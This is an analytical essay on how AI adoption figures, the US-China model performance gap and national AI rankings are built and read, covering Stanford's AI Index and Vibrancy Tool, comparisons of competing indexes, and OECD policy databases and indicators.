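The United States Census Bureau gets a much lower figure. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. Both figures can be right because they describe different groups of businesses. Of McKinsey's respondents, 38% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau samples American employers of every size, most of them small. It also asks about use in the previous two weeks, which excludes companies that tried AI earlier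 and stopped. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

The choice of denominator would produce a gap between AI adoption rates even if everybody answered the same question. A town might have one bank with 910 employees and nine shops with ten each. If only the bank uses AI, and 270 of its staff use it themselves, then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, 91% of its workers have an employer that uses AI, and 27% of its workers use AI themselves.

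The report also ranks the United States 24th for the share of its population using AI, at 28.3%. Microsoft estimated this from activity on its own products, adjusting for people who use other companies' devices. Just before this figure, the summary states that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. That number comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, though a reader could easily take it for a world average. The report therefore gives two very different figures for AI use in the same country.

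| Figure | Whom it describes | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Survey respondents in 105 countries, many of them at very large organisations | Their organisation uses AI in at least one business function |
| About 25% | American businesses of all sizes | The business used AI in the previous two weeks |
| 28.3% | The population of the United States | A person used an AI product, by Microsoft's estimate |
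| 53% | Americans aged 18 to 64 | A person reports using generative AI |

A politician can cite 25% to argue for subsidies for small firms, or 88% to warn a country against falling behind. Stanford HAI sensibly calls its survey results directional. McKinsey has asked about organisational use since 2017, so the rise over those years is better evidence than the level in any one year.

### The US-China performance gap

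The report's second takeaway is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's rating.

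A percentage is a poor way to express this difference because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, users would make the same choices, but the two models would have 503 and 464 points and the gap would be 8.4%. The difference in points is clearer. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 times out of 100.

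So the two models were close in what users liked, which is narrower than "performance". Stanford HAI notes that voters may not prefer the correct answer and that length or style can win votes. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can gain an advantage by testing several private versions of a model on Arena. An American lead in harder work, such as long programming tasks, could be larger or smaller than the votes suggest.

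The summary also claims that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Arena figures do not support this. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of the best American model, but Stanford HAI's web page says of the chart that "U.S. models lead throughout". The lead may have changed on other tests, but the summary does not mention any. By the report's measure, the gap was 0.4% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026.

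The 2.7% figure was about a month old when the report came out, and it soon went out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the leading Chinese developers have new models too. One alternative is to measure the gap in time. In December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. That estimate will go out of date just as quickly, but a lead in months is more informative to a legislator than a lead in percent.

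### What the fifteen takeaways are about

Many readers will never get past the fifteen takeaways at the front, so the choice of subjects there matters. Sorting them by main subject gives this picture:

| Subject | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| What AI models and robots can do | 4 | Faster progress, uneven abilities, household robots, AI for science |
| Competition and dependence between countries | 4 | The US-China gap, data centres and chips, investment and talent, national control over AI |
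| Use, jobs and economic value | 2 | Spread among the public, productivity and young workers |
| Medicine and education | 2 | Clinical tools, schools and skills |
| Environment | 1 | Emissions, electricity and water |
| Public opinion | 1 | Experts' and the public's expectations, trust in regulators |
| Safety | 1 | Patchy reporting of safety tests, rising incidents |

Only the sixth of the fifteen takeaways is mainly about safety, though a generous count would include one or two more. According to the takeaway on medicine, for example, just 5% of more than 500 studies of clinical AI used real clinical data, which matters greatly for patients. The chapter on responsible AI takes up about an eighth of the main text, so the imbalance is greater in the takeaways at the front of the report than in the chapters.

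Safety gets even less attention in Stanford's own publicity. None of the twelve takeaways in Lynch's summary is about safety, and the closest is about companies disclosing less about their models. The Decoder's journalist evidently noticed the safety finding, because the headline mentions "growing safety concerns", but the article gives figures only for test scores, investment, jobs, adoption and opinion.

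### How far to trust it

The AI Index's greatest strength is that outsiders can check so much of it. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, and an appendix explains the methods, down to the search terms for AI companies and the skills that make a job advertisement an AI job. Most of the errors and gaps above are visible only because of this openness, and a commercial publisher would have less reason to print the caveats. The investment figures go back to 2013 and the model counts to 2003, so readers can look for a trend instead of relying on one year. Stanford HAI also corrects mistakes. The first version of the research chapter said that running GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, might use more water in a year than 12 million people need to drink, and the revised report reduced this to 1.2 million.

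The main criticism of the AI Index concerns its suppliers. According to the report's introduction, organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it. Several of the report's own suppliers have such a stake. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and Microsoft sells AI tools. Their interest does not make their numbers wrong, and Microsoft's 28.3% is the lowest estimate of American use in the report. But a university's name on the cover can make a consultancy's survey look like academic research, and most people who quote the 88% probably don't know that it came from McKinsey.

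Stanford HAI assumes that the test scores companies report for their own models are accurate, although it notes in the same chapter that independent testers have found models doing worse than their developers claimed. The assumption is understandable because its team cannot rerun every test, but the report therefore includes some company claims that the team has not checked.

The other weakness is that the AI Index comes out only once a year. That schedule suits slow-changing subjects such as education much better than model rankings, which change within weeks. McKinsey published a newer survey in August 2026, but the AI Index probably won't include it before the spring of 2027. A legislator who uses the current edition's 88% figure in December 2026 is relying on survey answers from the summer of 2025.

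## How much does a country's AI rank depend on how the ranking is built?

Stanford HAI, Oxford Insights, the IMF and Tortoise Media all score countries on AI, using different methods. The United States comes at or near the top of every index, but most other countries' ranks depend heavily on the method. When the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati compared the indexes in 2025, India was fourth in one and 65th in another.

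Part of this difference comes from what the indexes are meant to measure, and part comes from arithmetic, which is easiest to see in a small invented index.

### Building a small index

An index maker has to choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, convert the indicators to a common scale, weight them and combine them. Suppose someone ranks three countries by AI strength using two indicators.

| Country | Private AI investment, billions of dollars | AI patents per million people |
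|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 14 |
| C | 28 | 9 |

The choice of indicators alone can reverse a ranking. The order would be A, C, B based only on investment and B, C, A based only on patents.

Adding dollars to patents makes no sense, so the index maker first puts both on the same scale. The commonest method is min-max rescaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

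C's investment is 18 above the lowest value in a range of 90, so C scores 20. Its patent figure is 5 above the lowest in a range of 10, so it scores 50. A scores 100 for investment and 0 for patents, and B scores 0 and 100.

The index maker then takes a weighted average, usually an arithmetic one:

score = w₁ × rescaled investment + w₂ × rescaled patents

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights, A and B tie on 50 points and C has 35. If investment gets 60% of the weight and patents 40%, A leads B by 60 points to 40. If the weights are swapped, B leads A by 60 to 40. The right weights depend on how much somebody thinks money matters compared with invention, so there is no way to work them out from the data.

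An arithmetic average also lets a country make up for a weakness with a strength. A ties for first place although it has the fewest patents. An index maker who thinks a country needs both money and invention might prefer a geometric average, which multiplies the values:

score = (rescaled investment)^w₁ × (rescaled patents)^w₂

With equal weights, the geometric average of two indicators is the square root of their product. A zero on either one would make the score zero, so the index maker rescales from 1 to 100 instead. A and B then each score √(100 × 1) = 10. C, which came last before, has rescaled values of 20.8 and 50.5 and now leads with a score of about 32. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric average in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health or schooling.

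Another choice is how to fill in missing data. One common solution is to give a country the median of the values that other countries reported. Suppose A stops reporting its patents. The median of B's 14 and C's 9 is 11.5, which is halfway along the new range, so A now gets 50 for patents instead of 0. Its overall score rises from 50 to 75 because it withheld its worst figure.

The last problem is that a country's score can change because of another country's data. If a fourth country, D, joins the index with investment of 1,000 and 4 patents per million people, the range for investment becomes 10 to 1,000, and A's investment of 100 scores only about 9 out of 100. A drops from joint first to last, behind C, although nothing in A has changed.

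| Version of the index | A | B | C | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 | 35 | – | A and B |
| 60% investment, 40% patents | 60 | 40 | 32 | – | A |
| 40% investment, 60% patents | 40 | 60 | 38 | – | B |
| Geometric average, equal weights | 10 | 10 | 32 | – | C |
| A's patents missing, equal weights | 75 | 50 | 10 | – | A |
| D joins, equal weights | 4.5 | 50 | 26 | 50 | B and D |

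I chose the numbers so that the order would change easily. Real indexes with dozens of indicators are more stable, but all of these effects occur in them too.

### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford ranks countries by "vibrancy", meaning the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The version described there ranks 36 countries using 42 indicators grouped into eight pillars. It rescales the indicators from 0 to 100 using the min-max method, fills gaps with the median, and takes weighted arithmetic averages, first within each pillar and then across the pillars.

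Four senior members of the AI Index team set the weights. Each rated every pillar and indicator from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median rating.

| Pillar | Share of total score | What it mostly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, notable models, open-source projects |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring and skills |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Semiconductor exports, supercomputers, internet speed |
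| Policy and governance | 11.4% | A national AI strategy, AI laws, mentions of AI in legislatures |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference papers on the subject |
| Education | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Social media posts about AI and their tone |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers on LinkedIn |

These shares depend on which data were available as well as on what Stanford considers important. The four raters considered education and responsible AI relatively important but lowered their weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. They gave three indicators a weight of zero for the same reason, so only 39 of the 42 affect the ranking. This is a sensible way to treat bad data, but it means that a subject nobody measures well can hardly influence a country's rank.

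Multiplying the weights through gives some odd results. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, counts for 4.4% of the total, more than the number of notable models (3.7%) or private investment (3.6%). The gap is wider in practice because the United States is an outlier in investment, like country D. In 2023 it attracted $67.2 billion of private investment and China attracted $7.8 billion, so China's rescaled value was only about 12 out of 100, assuming the lowest country had almost none. China's investment therefore added about 0.4 points to its score, while any country with a strategy got the full 4.4 points.

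Publishing a strategy could therefore raise a mid-table country's score ten times as much as attracting $8 billion. Only a country without a strategy can make that gain, but it is large, given that just nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth in 2023. The weights give some support to Levy Yeyati's anecdote about countries that publish strategies to become more visible in the indexes.

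The same outlier can lower a country's score while its industry grows. If the formula used the AI Index's 2025 investment figures ($285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China), China's rescaled value would fall to about 4, even though its investment had grown by about 60%.

The United Kingdom's third place also depended partly on the choice of indicators. It ranked first for the number of AI degree programmes taught in English and for mentions of AI in its parliament. Those two indicators supplied 5.3 of its 27.2 points under the published weights, and it led India by only 1.7 points. Counting English-language programmes favours English-speaking countries. The parliamentary count rises when a member quotes the ranking in a debate about AI, which slightly improves the country's position.

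Fattorini and colleagues warn that scores below the top few places are so close that a slight change in the weights can shift a country's rank considerably.

### Totals or amounts per person

The tool lets visitors switch between absolute figures and figures per person, and the order changes considerably. In 2023 the United States led the absolute ranking (70.1 points), followed by China (40.2), the United Kingdom (27.2), India (25.5) and the United Arab Emirates (22.7). Luxembourg led the ranking per person (46.8), followed by Singapore (43.7) and the United States (27.3). Finland, Ireland, Israel, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden also did well. Fattorini and colleagues do not highlight China or India on this measure.

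Which version is better depends on the question. Totals are more useful for judging which countries can afford to train the most powerful models, because the number of chips a company needs doesn't depend on the size of the population. To see how far AI has entered a country's working life, readers need figures per person. Those figures are less stable in small countries. In Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, a few companies can change the result.

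Even the ranking labeled "absolute" is partly relative, because several of its economic indicators are rates, such as the share of a country's LinkedIn members who work in AI. Luxembourg came third in the absolute version of Stanford's economic sub-index, with 26.3 points to China's 27.1, despite having a far smaller economy.

### How far the indexes agree

Levy Yeyati compared the indexes from Stanford, Tortoise, Oxford Insights and the IMF with the OECD's Going Digital indicators, which cover digital technology in general and are separate from the OECD.AI Index. The study calculated the correlation between each pair's scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

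The average across the five indexes was 0.47. Adding two indexes of AI governance and responsible AI, the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, lowered it to 0.33. The averages conceal large differences between pairs:

| Pair of indexes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Stanford and Tortoise | 0.88 |
| Stanford and IMF | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and Going Digital | 0.05 |
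| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

The rankings are moderately correlated, at 0.47, whereas unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about 0, so Levy Yeyati's conclusion that they "often disagree as much as they agree" is too strong. The four main AI indexes fall into two pairs. Stanford and Tortoise mostly measure how much AI research and business a country has, while Oxford Insights and the IMF mostly measure the quality of its institutions, networks and workforce. National income predicts scores in the second pair much better. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and whether a country is in Latin America together account for 39% of the variation in Oxford Insights' scores and 43% in the IMF's, but only 3% in Stanford's.

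Some of the disagreement also comes from which countries are compared, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. Oxford Insights and the IMF share well over 100 countries, rich and poor, and almost any two measures of readiness would put Denmark ahead of Chad. A comparison with Stanford can only use Stanford's 36 countries, most of them fairly rich or very large, and similar countries are harder to rank. The correlation of 0.32 would probably be higher if Stanford covered the whole world.

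Ranks are hard to compare across indexes that cover different numbers of countries. Estonia is 32nd in both Tortoise's index and Stanford's, but that puts it in the upper half of Tortoise's 83 countries and close to the bottom of Stanford's shorter list.

The study contains some careless errors. It says that Stanford's tool includes no Latin American country, although Brazil and Mexico are on Stanford's list. The notes to one chart give the number of countries outside Latin America as 306, which is more than there are in the world. These errors do not directly affect the correlations, and Levy Yeyati reports the same averages in a peer-reviewed version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026. Still, the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

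### India's four ranks

India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, the widest spread among the five countries that Levy Yeyati examines in detail. The spread for the United States is four places.

| Index, with edition | India's rank | Countries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 | 4 | 36 |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 10 | 83 |
| Oxford Insights, 2023 | 45 | 183 |
| IMF, 2023 | 65 | 174 |

Its ranks in the other three indexes fall in between. The bottom figure is unofficial because the IMF itself does not rank countries. It also differs from the 72nd place that the IndiaAI portal reported.

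Most of the spread probably comes from India's size. Its researchers ranked first in total AI conference citations in 2023 and third in total journal papers, and its programmers had the second-largest number of AI projects on GitHub. One per cent of India's population is about 14 million people, more than live in Sweden, so India can have one of the world's largest groups of AI engineers while the average Indian has a much worse internet connection than the average Swede. The IMF's index puts more weight on the average Indian's circumstances.

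These two ways of measuring led to a public disagreement at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Storyboard18 (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, divided countries into a first group that drives AI forward, a second that looks on, and a third that has yet to work out what is going on. NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers* reports that she put India in the second group. India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected. In Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*, he says he does not know the IMF's criteria, "but Stanford places India third globally in AI penetration, AI preparedness and AI talent". ThePrint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw rejects IMF Managing Director’s suggestion India is a 2nd tier* (2026) quotes him in almost the same words.

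India did come third in Stanford's tool, but for its overall vibrancy score. The IMF measures preparedness, but none of the eight pillars in the 2024 version of Stanford's tool does. The tool does include LinkedIn data on AI skills and talent, which the minister may have had in mind.

The government's own account of its AI strategy weakens the case for the ranking it chose. Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026) presents large-scale diffusion of AI as central to the country's approach. If that is India's strength, the IMF's measure of how ready a country is to adopt AI is more relevant than Stanford's count of papers and investment. Georgieva (2026) praised India on similar grounds a month later, urging the country in *A Global Vision for Indian AI* to share the benefits of "practical Indian AI" with the world.

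India's third place is sensitive to the method. It comes from the 2025 release of Stanford's tool, which uses data for 2024 and, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, a streamlined set of indicators. Republic World (2025) reported a sharp rise from seventh a year earlier, but Fattorini and colleagues had ranked India fourth for 2023, which would make the rise only one place. Stanford may have recalculated the 2023 ranking with the new indicators, which would explain the difference.

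India's score fell between the two releases, from 25.5 to 21.6, but it overtook the United Kingdom because the British score fell further, from 27.2 to 16.6. The releases used different sets of indicators, so their scores are not strictly comparable, and the drops do not show that either country went backwards. For the same reason, India's rise in the ranking is poor evidence that it made progress.

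Little of this reached the public. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* used a Visual Capitalist chart of Stanford's data and replaced "vibrancy" with "competitiveness". In May 2026, Rediff's *India Emerges As A Leader In Digital Economy And AI* covered another report, which ranked India fourth for "AI performance".

Some Indian critics object to AI rankings altogether. *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, an opinion article in The Pioneer by a theoretical physicist, argues that rankings treat every new AI system as progress and ignore whether officials can stop one that goes wrong. It cites a 2022 government audit which found that people eligible for welfare had been refused it because of failed identity checks and mismatched data, and that local officials could not override the system in time. The article suggests asking how many automated decisions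 a government can review in a day and how long it takes to correct a wrong one. These are good questions, but using them in a ranking would require comparable answers from dozens of governments. The article is wrong that India does well across readiness frameworks, where the country has placed 45th and 65th, but its argument does not depend on that claim.

### Old data in new indexes

The critics discussed so far ask whether an index ranks countries correctly. Tero Erkkilä, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, is more concerned with the policies that an index promotes through its choice of data. In *Global indicators and AI policy* (2023), he traced the data sources of seven indexes. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and three were new measures of AI.

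The new AI indexes contained little that was specific to AI. Erkkilä found that only three of the 42 indicators in Oxford Insights' 2021 index were: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI research papers it produced. Much of the rest came from the United Nations, the World Economic Forum and similar bodies. An index of cities' AI readiness from the consultancy Oliver Wyman had no AI-specific indicators, and one of its sources was *Doing Business*, a ranking that the World Bank later discontinued.

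Erkkilä argues that small organisations cannot afford to collect data for the whole world, so they reuse existing data, most of it collected to measure economic competitiveness. On this argument, an index made from these data presents AI policy as a matter of attracting talent, opening up data and supporting innovative companies, which competitiveness rankings already recommended. It leaves out subjects that do not fit, such as bias and accountability. The publishers speak of an AI revolution but, in Erkkilä's view, prescribe much the same policies as before.

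Erkkilä's best example comes from Oxford Insights, which tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries in 2020. It reported that many of the relevant values were hard to quantify and that global data were scarce. The United States and the United Kingdom, which led the main ranking, did badly on it. Oxford Insights left the results out of the 2021 index, and including them could have changed the order at the top considerably.

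Tortoise's index is a partial exception. Companies such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Crunchbase supplied 72% of its data, much of it specifically about AI. Yet Erkkilä finds the same emphasis on talent and innovation in it, which suggests that borrowed data isn't the only cause. Publishers may believe that AI policy is about competition, or think that their readers believe it.

Borrowing also helps explain a puzzle in Levy Yeyati's results. The average correlation between indexes is low, even though they share so much data. But the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes, which both rely heavily on general measures of development, are almost perfectly correlated. A government that has the same position in both has learned less than it might think, because the second is not an independent check on the first.

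Erkkilä examines the contents of the indexes and their accompanying reports, but does not test whether they led any government to change its policy. There is also a reasonable case for including general data in a readiness index, because a ministry cannot run AI services without electricity, networks and competent staff. Erkkilä's argument is strongest against indexes that are presented as measures of AI but measure general development.

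Chatham House, a British policy institute, objects that Oxford Insights gave having an AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use. It also points out that more than a dozen of Tortoise's indicators rely on LinkedIn, which is much more popular in some countries than in others. People describe their own skills in these profiles, and some exaggerate. Journal citations, another common indicator, tend to under-represent researchers from poorer countries.

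Chatham House objects more broadly to the idea of an AI race. A government that thinks it is in one may skip ethical safeguards to get ahead, or treat them as another way to win. Chatham House would rather look at the rule of law, press freedom and economic equality, which it considers necessary for AI to serve the public. That choice is as political as Stanford's, and a government that cared mainly about growth could reject it for the same reason.

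### What the index makers say

Stanford HAI's main defence of its *Global Vibrancy Tool* is that users can change the weights with sliders. The tool describes the default weights as the team's own assessment. In the announcement of the 2024 version, Stanford HAI's director of research, Vanessa Parli, called the adjustable weights unique among national AI indexes. All the data are public, so a critic who thinks education should count for more can work out how that would change the ranking.

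The sliders address the objection about weights, but not the objections about rescaling, missing data or the choice of indicators. They also do little for someone who reads "India third" in a newspaper, because Stanford HAI chose to publish a default ranking and that is the one people repeat.

Another defence is that a poor measure may lead to a better one. Parli told TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* that the tool should encourage people to collect better data on AI. Fattorini and colleagues say they kept the thin responsible AI pillar partly so that other researchers would contribute more measures. The 2025 release did revise the indicators, but every revision makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

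Levy Yeyati would keep a composite ranking as a starting point and add a second index, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, that does not rank countries. The new index would have a common core of indicators, and each country would add modules for its own priorities, such as innovation or social protection. Government, companies and civil society would agree on the weights. The index would report how far each country is from its own goals. Without ranks, it would not reward countries for overtaking a neighbour, but a government could choose goals it was already close to meeting. Newspapers and ministers could also keep quoting the composite ranking and ignore the second index.

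A less drastic change would be to publish a range of ranks. An index maker can recalculate the ranking thousands of times with different reasonable weights and ways of filling gaps in the data, then report that a country came, say, between third and ninth. Fattorini and colleagues mention that a future version could let users test different ways of filling gaps. A range would make a less striking headline than a single rank, and ministers would find it harder to cite at events like Davos.

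## What do the OECD and national governments measure?

Governments also produce their own figures on AI. They send some to the OECD, which publishes them side by side, and adopt others as official targets. Officials have more reason to act on a figure their own government has agreed to than on a ranking from Stanford or a consultancy. But the people who report these figures often work for the government being described, and many of the figures measure what a government has done without showing whether it helped.

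### The OECD's policy database

The OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory website in February 2020 to help governments carry out the AI principles they had adopted the year before. The site's main collection is a database of national AI policies, which visitors can browse and compare by country. It covers more than 90 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026). Marietta Karamanli, a French member of parliament, wrote the report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

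Governments supply most of the entries. OECD staff survey an official in each country, known as a contact point, about what the country is doing to build its AI capacity and make AI trustworthy. An entry can be a law, a research grant, a consultation or an advisory committee.

Some contact points list everything and others list much less, so the number of entries is a poor indicator of how active a government is. A country that passed a single law binding every company that uses AI to hire staff would have one entry, while a country that gave out twelve small grants would have twelve if its contact point entered each one.

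### Four evaluations among 814 initiatives

Susan Aaronson, a scholar of data and AI governance at George Washington University, compared the database with governments' own websites in an audit for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The audit covered the 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported by August 2022. Some did not match the information on those websites. For example, Aaronson could find no evidence of certain public consultations, and some of the links that governments had given the OECD were dead. OECD staff said that contact points may not have complete or current information from all the agencies that work on AI.

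Aaronson also examined whether governments had evaluated their programmes. An evaluation tests whether a programme achieved its objectives, whereas a report may only describe it. Four of the 814 entries were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, and Aaronson followed up every claim.

| What Aaronson found behind the claim | Initiatives |
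|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| Something labelled an evaluation, but with no method | 3 |
| No link at all | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that Aaronson could not translate | 1 |

Aaronson concludes that governments had evaluated four of their 814 programmes, or 0.49%. That is better read as a minimum, because a programme with no link to an evaluation may still have been evaluated, and the untranslated document from Japan may be a fifth evaluation. Governments told the OECD they had evaluated 48 programmes, which gives a rough upper figure of 6%.

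Aaronson judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent, and found no public sign that the OECD had drawn lessons from them. The audit also found that few initiatives had words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" in their titles, which Aaronson thinks may mean that few were directly about trust. Titles are poor evidence of this, since a data protection law could do more for public trust than a conference on ethical AI.

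The OECD replied that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. This was fair for a two-year-old strategy, though Aaronson pointed out that some of the programmes had started decades earlier. The answer is less convincing now that initiatives from 2019 are seven years old.

More recent figures suggest that evaluation is still uncommon. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports a 2026 OECD study in which 28% of OECD countries systematically assessed the effects of using AI in government, and only one in four systematically checked whether finished digital projects had delivered the intended results. These figures can't show whether evaluation has improved since 2022, because they count countries, while Aaronson counted programmes, and they cover only governments'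 own use of technology.

A minister who consults the database can learn what other governments have tried, but seldom whether it worked. This makes it easy to mistake a common policy for a successful one. For example, a government might see that thirty others have published an AI strategy and conclude that it should too.

### The live data

The Observatory also shows live data on subjects such as AI research and the demand for AI skills. Much of this data comes from partner institutions, as it does in the AI Index. In a note on its methods, the OECD warns that definitions of AI are still unsettled and that results may differ from its earlier research. It argues that timely trends are still useful to policymakers if the partners are open about their methods.

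The OECD counts a research paper as an international collaboration when its co-authors are at institutions in different countries. A paper by a scientist with posts in both Paris and Geneva could therefore count as international even if no foreign colleague worked on it. The OECD acknowledges that this method may overstate collaboration in countries where double appointments are common.

Its estimates of AI investment depend on a bolder assumption. National accounts show how much a country spends on computers or staff training, but not how much of that is for AI. As the OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains, the statisticians multiply the total by a share that they can observe:

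estimated AI spending = total spending in a category × AI's share of a related activity

For the pay of university teachers, the share is the percentage of degree programmes that are about AI. For research and development, it combines AI's share of patents with its share of publications. For corporate training and computer hardware, it is AI's share of the country's patents.

Suppose companies in one country spend €10 billion on training, and 3% of the country's patents are for AI. The estimate for AI training is then €300 million. If one electronics company files a large batch of AI patents and the share increases to 4%, the estimate rises to €400 million, although companies have not provided any more training.

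The OECD's estimate can include a bank's computers and a university's lecturers, unlike the private investment figures in the AI Index. But the estimate's accuracy depends on whether patents follow the rest of a country's AI activity, and they probably track it more closely in manufacturing countries than in countries whose companies mostly buy AI from abroad.

### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD combined some of the Observatory's indicators with new ones in the OECD.AI Index. The technical paper, OECD (2026), counts 28 indicators, all specific to AI, which avoids the main fault that Erkkilä found in older indexes. The statisticians fill gaps, rescale, weight and combine the indicators, much as in the invented index of three countries above. They group them under five components, one for each recommendation that the OECD makes to governments:

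- investing in AI research and development;
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI;
- shaping a governance and policy environment for AI;
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market;
- cooperating internationally for trustworthy AI.

According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2026), the first edition gives results for 2023 and 2024 and shows marked differences between countries and between components. Even the 2024 results were more than a year old when the OECD published them.

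#### Where safety went

The OECD AI Principles consist of five recommendations to governments and five principles for trustworthy AI. Under these five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it.

The OECD originally wanted an index that reflected all ten of its AI Principles. In an early description of the project, it said policymakers need to assess how trustworthy and innovative AI policies and practices are, and how they benefit people and the planet. It also listed trust among the subjects that other indexes fail to capture. The published Index has components only for the five recommendations, so safety can enter only as part of another subject, most obviously governance or international cooperation.

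The OECD says the Index focuses on AI-related policies, institutions and other matters relevant to carrying out its Recommendation, so an indicator in it would be more likely to record a policy than an outcome. A country can get credit in this kind of index for having a safety regulator, but finding out whether the regulator has prevented any harm would require studying the hospitals, banks and companies it supervises.

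The OECD has good reason to concentrate on policies, since governments control them. European ministers missed a research target for two decades that depended mostly on what companies did. Governments would have even less control over safety outcomes, because a hospital in Portugal may be using a model from California. A government could follow every OECD recommendation and still have poor safety outcomes in a given year.

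Even so, a reader may take a high score for governance as a sign that a country's AI systems are safe. The Observatory has material that comes closer to measuring safety. According to Karamanli, it has a monitor of AI incidents and a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and 130 metrics for trustworthy AI. But the metrics are for people who develop or use a particular system. To turn one into a national indicator, a statistical office would have to list the AI systems in use in the country and test a representative sample. The Index is modular, so the OECD could add such an indicator if anyone managed to produce it.

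A separate OECD score covers safeguards more directly, though only in the public sector. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes the score as part of the Digital Government Index, based on central governments' answers to a survey. The questions cover strategies, oversight and ethics bodies, openness about algorithms, and how widely officials use AI. A government therefore scores higher for having an oversight body, regardless of how often that body stops anything. The 2025 edition has no data for the United States or Germany, which did not take part.

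#### Governments as judges and contestants

The OECD consulted widely on the OECD.AI Index. Its expert group, which included people from Stanford HAI and the European Commission, met eight times in two years. The OECD also presented the methods and results five times to its working party on AI governance, where member governments have delegates.

Involving governments probably makes the Index more influential, as Parks and Masaki's survey suggests, but it also gave them a chance to object to indicators that would embarrass them. There is no evidence that any did. A university, however, can add such indicators without asking the countries concerned.

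The OECD says that the Index is not a ranking, an absolute measure or a prescription of which policies to adopt. It also advises care when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. These warnings are sensible, but the Index still gives countries scores, which a journalist can rank as easily as the IMF's. The Index leaves out China and India, which are not OECD members. The OECD hopes to extend it to other countries that have signed up to its Recommendation.

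Some legislators want the OECD to measure different things. The draft resolution in Karamanli's report, which a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly adopted on 8 September 2026, calls for a new scorecard on AI at work. It would show the spread of AI alongside the share of employers that involved workers in introducing it, the share of systems assessed for their effects on rights and working conditions, and the effects on wages, hours and health. Several of these are outcomes, which would be much harder to collect than a list of policies but would let readers see whether countries where AI spread fast were treating workers well. Measures of adoption cannot show that.

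The OECD has at least set a test of influence for another of its products, the AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments plan their policies. According to a post on the OECD's AI blog, the toolkit's success will depend on the policies it helps shape, and there should be concrete cases to point to within a year. That is a much better test than counting citations.

### Rating the technology against people

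The OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in beta on 3 June 2025, rate the technology rather than countries. They have nine scales, each for a human ability: vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, handling objects, robotic intelligence, critical thinking (including reflection on one's own thinking), and learning and memory. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

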